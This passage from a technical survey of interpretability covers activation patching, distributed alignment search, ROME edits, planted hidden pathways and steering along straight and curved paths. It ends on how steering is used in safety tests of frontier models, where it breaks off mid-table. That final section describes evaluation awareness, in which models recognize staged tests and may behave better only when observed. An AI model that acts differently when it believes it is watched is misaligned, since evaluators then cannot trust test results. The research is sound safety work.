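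Copying either coordinate alone, or the whole activation, does not change the output. But suppose the researcher swaps along v = (1, 1)/√2, from an input with activation (1, 0) into one with activation (−1, 0). The projections on v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the swap adds √2 · v = (1, 1) and the result is (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, although it was 0 for both inputs. The inputs differ only in the disconnected coordinate, but because v has equal components along both coordinates, the swap adds half of that difference to the dormant one.

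The feed-forward layers of a language model can contain many such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each of these layers computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on later computation, but activations can still differ along them.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then says that one of them gave something away and breaks off before naming the recipient. If John is the giver, the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had traced how it does so. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes almost nothing.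 The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names, both in that feed-forward layer and in the residual stream just after it. They then swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order, which should make the model choose the wrong name:

| What they copied, at the last word | Average reduction in the preference for the right name | Swaps that flipped the answer |
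|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the main name-copying heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The preference is the difference between the two names' logits, so a 100% reduction would bring that difference to zero. In the feed-forward layer, swapping one direction had a sizable effect, although swapping the whole activation had a slight effect the opposite way. Most of the direction's effect vanished when its disconnected part was removed. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which are very unlikely to represent the order of names.

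The paper's example of a successful swap uses the direction in the residual stream. The direction's effect barely depends on the part of it that the name-copying heads can't read, and the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive. A dormant pathway is less likely in the residual stream because everything the network has computed so far at that position passes through it, whereas the real signal can bypass a swap made in a feed-forward layer.

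### Editing facts where they are not stored

Some methods change a fact in a model by editing one weight matrix. ROME, for example, changes the output matrix W of a feed-forward layer to W + abᵀ. For an activation x, the edit adds (b·x)a to the layer's output. The vector b detects the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and a pushes the model toward the new answer, such as Rome. ROME's developers used a form of activation patching to locate the fact and chose where to edit based on the result. But Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits also work in layers where the fact does not appear to be stored.

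Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. Changing x to x − (v·x)v before the layer's output step adds −(v·x)Wv to the output, which has the same form as the edit. Any disconnected part of v changes the detector v·x but not the output direction Wv, so v can detect the subject through variation the model never uses. In GPT-2 XL, they approximated ROME edits this way across a wide range of middle layers. When they removed the disconnected part of v, the probability of the new answer rose by less than a thousandth of the possible amount.

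Makelov and colleagues conclude that one can probably change a fact a model recalls by editing almost any feed-forward layer between where the model computes the fact and where it uses it. If so, a successful edit at one layer is little evidence that the model stores the fact there, and the same is true of a steering vector that works best at a particular layer.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

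Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of distributed alignment search, reject this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main objection uses a small network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x.

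Everyone agrees that the third coordinate carries the signal. Swapping it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 makes the output 5. Swapping along the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the state (3, 2, 1), which also outputs 5. To tell such directions apart, Makelov and colleagues remove the disconnected part of a direction and check whether the effect survives. But the accepted direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which adds nothing to the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along what remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the intended change to 5, so the test rejects the accepted direction.

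This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length of 0.45. Rescaling the vector to length 1 removes the loss, making the output exactly 5. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does this rescaling, but they say it would make the loss worse. After rescaling, the illusory direction also passes the test, because the network has only one output and removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the accepted one. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden coordinates makes the illusory direction take the role of the faithful one. In GPT-2, the division into layers and heads makes the distinction less artificial.

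Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that solves the task about 92% of the time, which they count as a failure to find anything. The model's preference for the right name can fall by a large percentage without changing its answer. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference falls by about 50%. In the experiments on facts, the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return one fixed answer, so its success is unsurprising.

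The criticism of the fact experiments is sound, but the one about accuracy matters less than it seems. The two groups agree about GPT-2 but disagree about whether the method would have misled anyone. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer, and concluded that the feed-forward layer carries hardly any information about the names' order. A researcher who insisted on high accuracy would not have been misled in this case, but that doesn't show that high accuracy is always enough. Wu and colleagues add that they would consider a well-supported case a discovery about "latent causal structure" in the network. That is reasonable if the claim is about what the network can do, but Makelov and colleagues were asking what it does on ordinary inputs.

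### Parts that outperform the whole

In the residual stream of GPT-2, swapping the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, while swapping the whole activation reduced it by 123.6%. Other researchers have reported similar results, and benchmarks rank methods partly by the size of their effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) asked in *Whose Effect Is It?* how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole.

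Let Δ = h′ − h be the difference between the two activations, and let g be the gradient of the output measure. For a small change, swapping along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

(g·d)(d·Δ)

If we add up these effects over a full set of perpendicular directions, we get g·Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. The effect of one direction can therefore exceed the total only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

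Suppose the activations for two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is g = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does swapping along the first coordinate, the only one that differs. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of 1.207, and swapping along the direction perpendicular to that has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction's extra effect comes from changing the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. The halfway direction therefore has a larger effect than the first coordinate but represents the difference between the inputs less accurately. If the gradient is instead (0, 1), copying the whole activation has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, and it is the extreme case of a much more general inflation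 of effects.

How much the effect can be inflated depends on the angle θ between Δ and g. Swapping along the best single direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the last activation before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. The median was about 80 degrees, which gives a factor of 3.3.

They then trained directions on up to 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Distributed alignment search usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a direction for making the predicted answer more likely. At the last activation, directions trained this way had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, by a median factor of 1.6 to 3.0 depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to a squared error that targets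 the effect of whole-state patching, the median direction's effect was within 3% of that target.

Deeper inside the network, where most researchers apply the method, the cross-entropy directions had significantly larger effects than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations in six smaller models. At 4,300 locations they changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers also copied a second region of the sentence. Most of these changes were small. Holding the model's attention weights at their unpatched values removed 58% of the total excess over whole-state patching, so a learned direction often works by making later tokens attend more to the patched location. Training the directions to match each location's own whole-state effect again removed most of the excess. This is unsurprising, since a direction trained to produce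 a given effect should come close to it, but it shows that the size of a learned effect largely reflects the training objective the researcher chose.

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues reported that one direction in Pythia-1.4B scored 109.8% at switching the model between positive and negative sentiment. They swapped the direction at every position of a layer, where copying the whole activation scores 100% by construction. Taken literally, the result means that one direction carried more sentiment than the model's entire state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code, they got 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85% to 137%, so the excess over 100% may be noise. Among seven models, only Pythia-410M came close to a reliable excess, at 198.8%, and its interval still included 100% after a correction for the small number of training runs.

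Their proposed reporting check starts by measuring whole-state patching at the same location. Where whole-state patching has a positive effect, researchers should report the learned effect as a multiple of it and attribute any excess to the training objective. Where it has none, they should not interpret the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location. In either case, they should repeat the swap with attention weights held fixed. The table applies the check to a small Qwen model judging the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", with effects as multiples of the effect of replacing the whole input:

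| Location | Whole-state patching | Learned direction | Share removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 88% |
| Last activation before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The network itself transmits about five times as much through "sweet" at layer 8 as through "cherished" at layer 10, but a map of learned effects alone would make "cherished" look more important.

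The check compares only the sizes of effects, so it can't establish whether a direction is the right one. Swapping along a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state even when the direction is close to correct, as the accepted direction in GPT-2 probably is. A wrong direction can also have a modest effect. In most tasks, swapping along an untrained mean difference had nearly the same effect as patching the whole state, which is consistent with a vector that describes how the inputs differ. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that their numbers don't apply to steering, where the researcher chooses the strength.

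### States that no input produces

Both inflated effects and dormant pathways involve activations outside the model's natural range. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily swaps create such activations. Suppose a model's activations for some class fill a disk of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disk, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it. The same problem arises for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. The researchers also measured departures from the natural range in practice, for swaps along mean differences, for activations rebuilt by sparse autoencoders and for distributed alignment search.

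A departure from the internal states that natural inputs produce is harmless if nothing later in the network responds to it. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, because the intervention can then produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The harm also depends on the claim, since such a pathway is not a problem if the goal is only to show that a direction can control the model.

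Grant and colleagues give an example in which the mean difference itself does the damage. A small network computes three hidden units from a four-number activation and outputs class A if any of them is active. Each class contains two kinds of input:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
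| B, first kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, plus the mean difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, plus the mean difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the mean difference turns both kinds of B into A. For the first kind, the change depends entirely on unit 3, which no natural input activates. The researchers say the vector crosses the boundary only this way, but the second kind of B crosses it through unit 1, which natural A inputs also use. One steering vector can therefore work through the model's normal mechanism on some inputs and through one that natural inputs don't use on others, with the same visible result.

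This happens because class A has two clusters. The average activation for A, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), activates no unit, so the network would not classify it as an A. The mean difference points toward a region where the network has no natural response for A, and the output there depends on weights that were not trained to handle it.

A hidden pathway can also go undetected until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces class A in some contexts, but in others it produces a third class that neither the context nor the original input would have produced alone. Researchers would have to test every context to rule this out.

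Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by adding a term to the training objective that pulls each patched activation toward the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama-based model, this brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, it also helped the learned directions transfer to new classes. But a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway, and the researchers had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

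### Telling right mechanisms from wrong ones

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, but an intervention can activate them. To test whether a successful intervention relied on a planted pathway, the researchers switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer changed back. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing the right verb form for a subject and choosing "he" or "she".

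Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not reliably detect interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, and neither exceeded 0.62 anywhere. Interventions that used a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the model's decision through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. A researcher who keeps only the interventions closest to natural activations may therefore select those that work through the wrong mechanism.

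Their own test forces each feed-forward neuron later in the network back into the range observed on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The test detected successes that came from the wrong mechanism with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with similar natural ones raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of those cases, but it stayed at chance on pronouns in Qwen.

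Distributed alignment search was very good at finding the planted pathways. When a pathway drove neurons outside their normal ranges, 81% to 100% of the search's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on it. In GPT-2, about nine in ten of these interventions succeeded, and about nine in ten of the successes used the wrong mechanism, which counters the suggestion that high accuracy protects against illusions. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, a penalty for unnatural activity later in the network reduced the share of successes that used the wrong mechanism from nearly all to under 5%. But when the researchers barred the search from the directions that carried the real signal, most of its remaining successes on the pronoun task came from planted pathways, even with the penalty.

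Experiments with planted pathways show what a search will do if a convenient shortcut exists, but not how often real models contain one. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. This is encouraging for steering, because the interventions included adding mean differences at up to five times their natural length. The clearest exception was a search in Qwen that could not use the main directions of variation. About 30% of its successes on verb forms depended on out-of-range activity, although nobody can confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

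The check is reassuring only about hidden pathways that push neurons outside their ranges. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism when neurons left their ranges, and at most 2.6% when they did not. It also doesn't cover pathways that work through attention, and those pathways accounted for most of the inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured inside the network.

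### What happens without the assumption of linearity

Since some concepts lie on curves or in separate clusters, it seems natural to let distributed alignment search learn a curved map in place of a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this removes the content of the test. If the map can be any invertible function, it can match any algorithm to any neural network, so that every swap of the algorithm's variables has a corresponding swap in the network with the same result. The theorem makes five assumptions:

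- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions for a language model. Roughly, each activation identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can compute from the activation what the algorithm would do. For every output, there is also an activation that produces it, so the map can send the swapped state to one that gives the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher wanted to attribute to the network.

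The proof shows only that such a map exists. It doesn't show that the map can be learned from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training flexible maps on the name task in Pythia models and checking them on held-out examples. The maps reached essentially perfect accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, since it assumes a network that solves the task. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a sufficiently complex map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

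Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. Restricting the search to rotations therefore keeps the test informative, but it assumes something about how models encode information, so the test can't be used as evidence for that assumption. For example, in a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal, linear maps found the intermediate comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Flexible maps found them in every layer. Either the third layer encodes the comparisons nonlinearly or the flexible maps computed the comparisons themselves. Accuracy alone doesn't show which, because the most complex maps also exceeded 80% on an untrained version of the network. A researcher who suspects a curved representation would have to specify the kind of curve in advance and show that the same kind of map fails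 on an untrained network.

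## Experiments on curved representations and abrupt switches

Researchers can test a specific curve for the days of the week, a circle, and several groups have steered language models both around it and straight across it. Steering straight across can also reach the target day, so reaching the target is weak evidence about how a model lays out a concept. Measurements taken partway along the path are more informative.

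### A straight push across a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar sparse autoencoder features. The days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle in one group's subspace, and the months lie around a circle in another's. To test whether models use the circle of days, the team gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to a position on a unit circle, moved that position to another day's, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

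Engels and colleagues also set Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle. The model's top answer depended mainly on the angle, not on the distance from the center. GPT-2 also has a circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can use it.

Suppose two days lie at points a and b on a unit circle, separated by an angle θ. Adding a fraction t of the mean difference b − a gives

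a + t(b − a)

At t = 1 this is exactly b, so the push succeeds. The same would be true if the seven days were scattered at random. On the way, the distance from the center is

r(t) = √(1 − 2t(1 − t)(1 − cos θ))

which is smallest at the midpoint, where it equals cos(θ/2).

| Days apart | Angle between them | Midpoint's distance from the center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51° | 0.90 |
| 2 | 103° | 0.62 |
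| 3 | 154° | 0.22 |

The angle also changes unevenly along the line. Between Monday and Thursday, the nearest day is Monday for the first 36% of the line, Tuesday and Wednesday for 14% each, and Thursday for the rest. Along the circle, Tuesday and Wednesday would each be nearest for a third of the path. Even a model that responded smoothly to the angle would therefore seem to stay on Monday and then switch quickly to Thursday.

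A more common steering vector for Tuesday would be the average Tuesday activation minus the average for the other six days. On the circle, it points from the center toward Tuesday and has a length of 7/6. Adding it once to Friday produces a point about halfway between the circle and the center, closest in direction to Wednesday. Adding it twice produces a point closest in direction to Tuesday, but 1.5 times as far from the center as the circle. The stronger push works if the model uses the angle to determine the day.

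No single vector represents "one day later" when the days of the week lie on a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps add up to zero. The mean difference between each day and the next is therefore zero, even when the circle is clear.

### Following the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared steering along straight and curved paths in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts asked for a day, month, letter or age, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

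Along the curve, the model's favored answer changed in calendar order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, which the researchers call "teleportation", and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day near the middle. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve through the answer probabilities that the unsteered model produces, and calculated each path's average distance from it:

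| Task | Path along the curve | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved path has a built-in advantage because it runs through the average activation for every intermediate answer. We would expect the model to name Tuesday when given the average activation for Tuesday. Wurgaft and colleagues got better evidence from a reverse experiment. They chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring the activations to follow the curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for a straight line.

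They found similar jumps when they steered in a straight line through a grid the model had learned from its prompt. In a small video model of a car on a hill, steering in a straight line blurred the car and then made it appear at its destination.

Straight paths can also miss intermediate values of a continuous quantity. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tried to shift a model's predictions from a bell curve centered on 300 to one centered on 500 by pushing activations partway toward those for 700. A straight push scattered the predictions widely, while a path along the curve of the activations kept them close to a bell curve of the intended width. *Curveball Steering* reproduced the problem on artificial surfaces. Straight steering worsened as curvature increased, and stronger pushes widened the gap between straight and curved steering.

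### Seven points or a ring

A smooth curve through seven points, one for each day of the week, doesn't show that the model represents anything between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this by steering much earlier in the network, at layer 2. It took sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and moved the activation at the day's name around the ring. The output and the later activations barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. A small push along the ring changed Llama's layer-28 activation 3.7 times as much between days as at them. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL.

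On the prompts from Wurgaft and colleagues' manifold-steering study, steering at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering at layer 28 produced a smooth change. The smoothness they observed therefore depends on steering close to the output, where few layers remain to amplify or suppress differences.

Engels and colleagues had suggested that the space between days might represent time, because phrases like "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation toward Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama, but the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict the hour of an event, such as a train's departure, moving the day's activation halfway to its neighbor changed the prediction by about a minute. Moving the activation equally far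 off the ring, in the direction that separates early from late, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

The researchers also looked for uncertainty between days, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentence became less decisive, the activation moved along one day's direction, or spoke, toward the center of the ring instead of around the ring toward the other day. In about 33,000 web page excerpts, the days formed seven separate clusters once they removed the shift that each context gave to all seven days.

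These results look more like seven ordinary directions, with length reflecting confidence, than like one circular variable. That is close to Olah's "Intensity as Scaling", so the best-known example of a curved representation may be more linear than it looks. Gupta and colleagues are cautious about the sensitivity measurements, because nobody has established that low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations, and the names of the days account for part of the pattern. Weekdays are also discrete in ordinary language, so a continuous concept such as color could behave differently.

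### Identifiable and traversable concepts

Intermediate states are easier to check for in images, where hair can visibly be between straight and coily. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, studied the text-to-image model FLUX.1. For each concept, they wrote five ordered prompts, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and generated all five images from the same initial noise. The prompts produced a gradual progression. When the researchers instead increased the strength of a fixed steering vector, the hair stayed straight for most of the range and then suddenly curled.

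They use this result to distinguish two properties. A concept is linearly *identifiable* if directions distinguish its states, and linearly *traversable* if moving along a straight line also passes through the states in between. A steering vector that turns straight hair into coily hair is evidence only that the endpoints are identifiable. The weekday example adds the possibility that a model has identifiable states with no path between them.

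Butt and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with a learned curve that has a single coordinate, so the direction of the push depends on how far the image has already changed. The curve's predicted changes had an average cosine of 0.55 with the real ones, compared with 0.37 for a straight line. For hair, the figures were 0.88 and 0.20. Even when fitted only to the first three hair types, the curve could produce curly and coily hair. But it left unexplained 47% of the variation in the activation changes caused by the prompts, compared with 62% for the line.

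The paper's measure of curvature also needs careful interpretation. For most intermediate prompts, more than 0.7 of the displacement from the starting point was perpendicular to the line between the endpoints. The researchers conclude that at most 30% lay along the line. But if the measure is a ratio of lengths, as its name "residual norm" implies, a perpendicular part of 0.7 leaves a parallel part of 0.71 by Pythagoras's theorem. Some departure from the line is also expected because each prompt uses different words, and the study has no comparison showing how much the wording alone would cause.

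Curvature can't fully explain the jumps. For human age, the five activations lay fairly close to a line, yet linear steering still turned a young face abruptly into an elderly one.

### From log-odds to a sudden switch

The S-shaped response that Bigelow and colleagues describe can make a behavior switch abruptly even if the concept is perfectly linear. It follows if a linear classifier can recover the behavior's log-odds L from the activation h. If p is the behavior's probability,

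L = log(p / (1 − p)) = w·h + b

Adding αv to h changes the log-odds to L + α(w·v). Solving for the probability gives

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ)

The slope of this curve with respect to α is (w·v)p(1 − p), which is about 25 times as large at p = 50% as at p = 1%. Raising the probability from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 units of log-odds. If a researcher tests strengths spaced 6 units of log-odds apart, at most one of them can fall in that range, and the behavior will look almost two-valued. The gradation is even harder to see in individual replies, because each one either refuses or complies, even when the probability is 50%.

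Bigelow and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They varied the steering strength and put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. In their model, the two influences add:

L = b + aα + γNᵏ

N is the number of examples, and k is below 1 because each new example adds less than the one before. The table extends the earlier invented example, in which b = −6 and a = 2, with γ = 1 and k = ½, and shows the persona's probability:

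| Examples in the prompt | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The same increase in α from 0 to 1 adds less than two percentage points without examples and 38 points with either 16 or 36 examples. In the real experiments, the model's predictions of how many examples it would take for the persona to dominate correlated at 0.97 with the observed numbers.

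The linear relation held only up to a strength of about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others. At much larger strengths, the answers approached 50–50 even after many examples. Bigelow and colleagues derived their formula by assuming a linear feature, but the good fit within this range doesn't establish one. Tan and colleagues' point about local linearity applies here too. Many vectors would shift the log-odds in proportion to their strength over a small range, so the S-shape is not evidence for or against a linear representation.

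### Middle stages without a middle representation

With more than two possible words, a straight push can produce either a gradual progression or a jump. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyzed a simplified language model with a linear output step. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of word z in contexts with the concept, minus its average in contexts without it. Steering with the mean difference changes the word's probability to

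p(z, α) ∝ p(z) · exp(αM(z))

As α grows, a word becomes more likely while its M is above the average M of the words the model currently predicts. It becomes less likely once words with higher M have raised that average above its own M. Most words therefore rise and then fall in probability, while the word with the highest M keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed this pattern in eleven real models.

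In the following invented example, "fine", "happy" and "ecstatic" have M = 0, 1 and 2. The two models differ only in how likely each word is before steering:

| Strength | Model A: fine / happy / ecstatic | Model B: fine / happy / ecstatic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% / 27% / 1% | 94% / 5% / 2% |
| 2 | 21% / 58% / 21% | 42% / 16% / 42% |
| 4 | 1% / 27% / 72% | 2% / 5% / 94% |

Model A's most likely word changes from "fine" to "happy" to "ecstatic", while model B's switches directly from "fine" to "ecstatic", even though the vector has the same linear effect on the words' logits in both. A skipped middle stage therefore does not by itself show that the representation is curved, and a middle stage that does appear may not match an intermediate state inside the model.

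Extremely strong steering removes the influence of the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in a standard transformer, the logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector, because the vector dominates the activation and the final normalization rescales the result. The model can then produce words related to the concept simply because the output layer associates the vector with them.

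### Jumps before the output

Some switches occur before the model converts logits into probabilities. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations of two prompts after the first layer and replaced one with points on the straight line to the other. They measured how far the activation after the last layer moved. For unrelated prompts, this last activation barely changed at first, changed sharply near the middle and then barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed more evenly.

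Models with random weights showed almost no jump, and the jump became sharper with training and larger model size. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several model families, though not in Gemma. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) also describes natural activations as robust to small pushes, and earlier work found that this effect was stronger farther from the intervention. Later layers seem to pull slightly altered activations back toward the same output until the change becomes large enough.

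The S-curve produced by converting log-odds to probability can't explain these jumps, since they occur in the activations themselves. Researchers can distinguish the two causes by plotting log-odds, instead of probability, against steering strength. A straight line means the conversion to probability accounts for the switch, while a step means something earlier in the network does. A step still doesn't show that the steered layer represents the concept nonlinearly, because later layers can apply a threshold to a linear signal.

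A sharper test compares partly steered activations with those the model produces for intermediate inputs, and checks whether both affect later layers in the same way. For weekdays, the straight and curved paths end at the same activation, so only the points in between can distinguish them. At layer 2, even the curved path did not produce a gradual change.

This test requires inputs with known intermediate values, which are easy to write for hair but harder for refusal or sycophancy. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested such behaviors. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) offer a partial substitute in *MetaSteer*, a learned intervention whose push can vary with the context. Its average push agreed closely with the mean difference for some concepts and much less for others. Jafari and colleagues point out, however, that low agreement with one vector doesn't rule out another fixed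 direction.

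## Steering in the safety assessment of frontier models

When researchers steer a model from Monday toward Thursday, they know which days should come in between. Safety testers have no such reference, because nobody knows in advance how a new model will behave in real use. AI companies test models in staged scenarios before release, and recent models often recognize that the scenarios are staged. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave differently when the task is real.

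Outside evaluators already treat evaluation awareness as a serious obstacle. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that it was the main concern that METR, an independent evaluator, had about the alignment assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

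### From suppressed awareness to deployment behavior

Researchers use steering to estimate how much of a model's good behavior depends on evaluation awareness. They build a vector for "this is a test", subtract it while the model works through a scenario, and compare the number of harmful actions with and without the subtraction. If the model behaves worse with the vector subtracted, they infer that awareness had been improving its behavior, and they treat the steered result as closer to what the model would do in deployment.

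The difficulty is that the experiment measures only a total:

change in misbehavior = effect of reduced awareness + effect of everything else the vector does

Suppose a model never misbehaves in a test, but misbehaves in 8% of scenarios after steering with an awareness vector. If the vector also impaired the model's reasoning, and this caused 5 points of the increase, the change in awareness accounts for only 3 points. But if the impairment prevented the model from completing some harmful actions, and this lowered the rate by 5 points, the change in awareness accounts for 13. A result of zero is also ambiguous, because side effects could cancel out the effect of awareness. Comparison vectors can measure these side effects, but only if their own side effects resemble those of the awareness vector.

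The inference also depends on two assumptions that are not obviously true: that awareness of being tested makes a model behave better, and that a model without the test signal acts as it would in a real situation.

### Fourteen vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies this reasoning to a released model. Anthropic suspected 14 vectors of representing or supporting evaluation awareness:

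| How Anthropic found them | Vectors |
|---|---|
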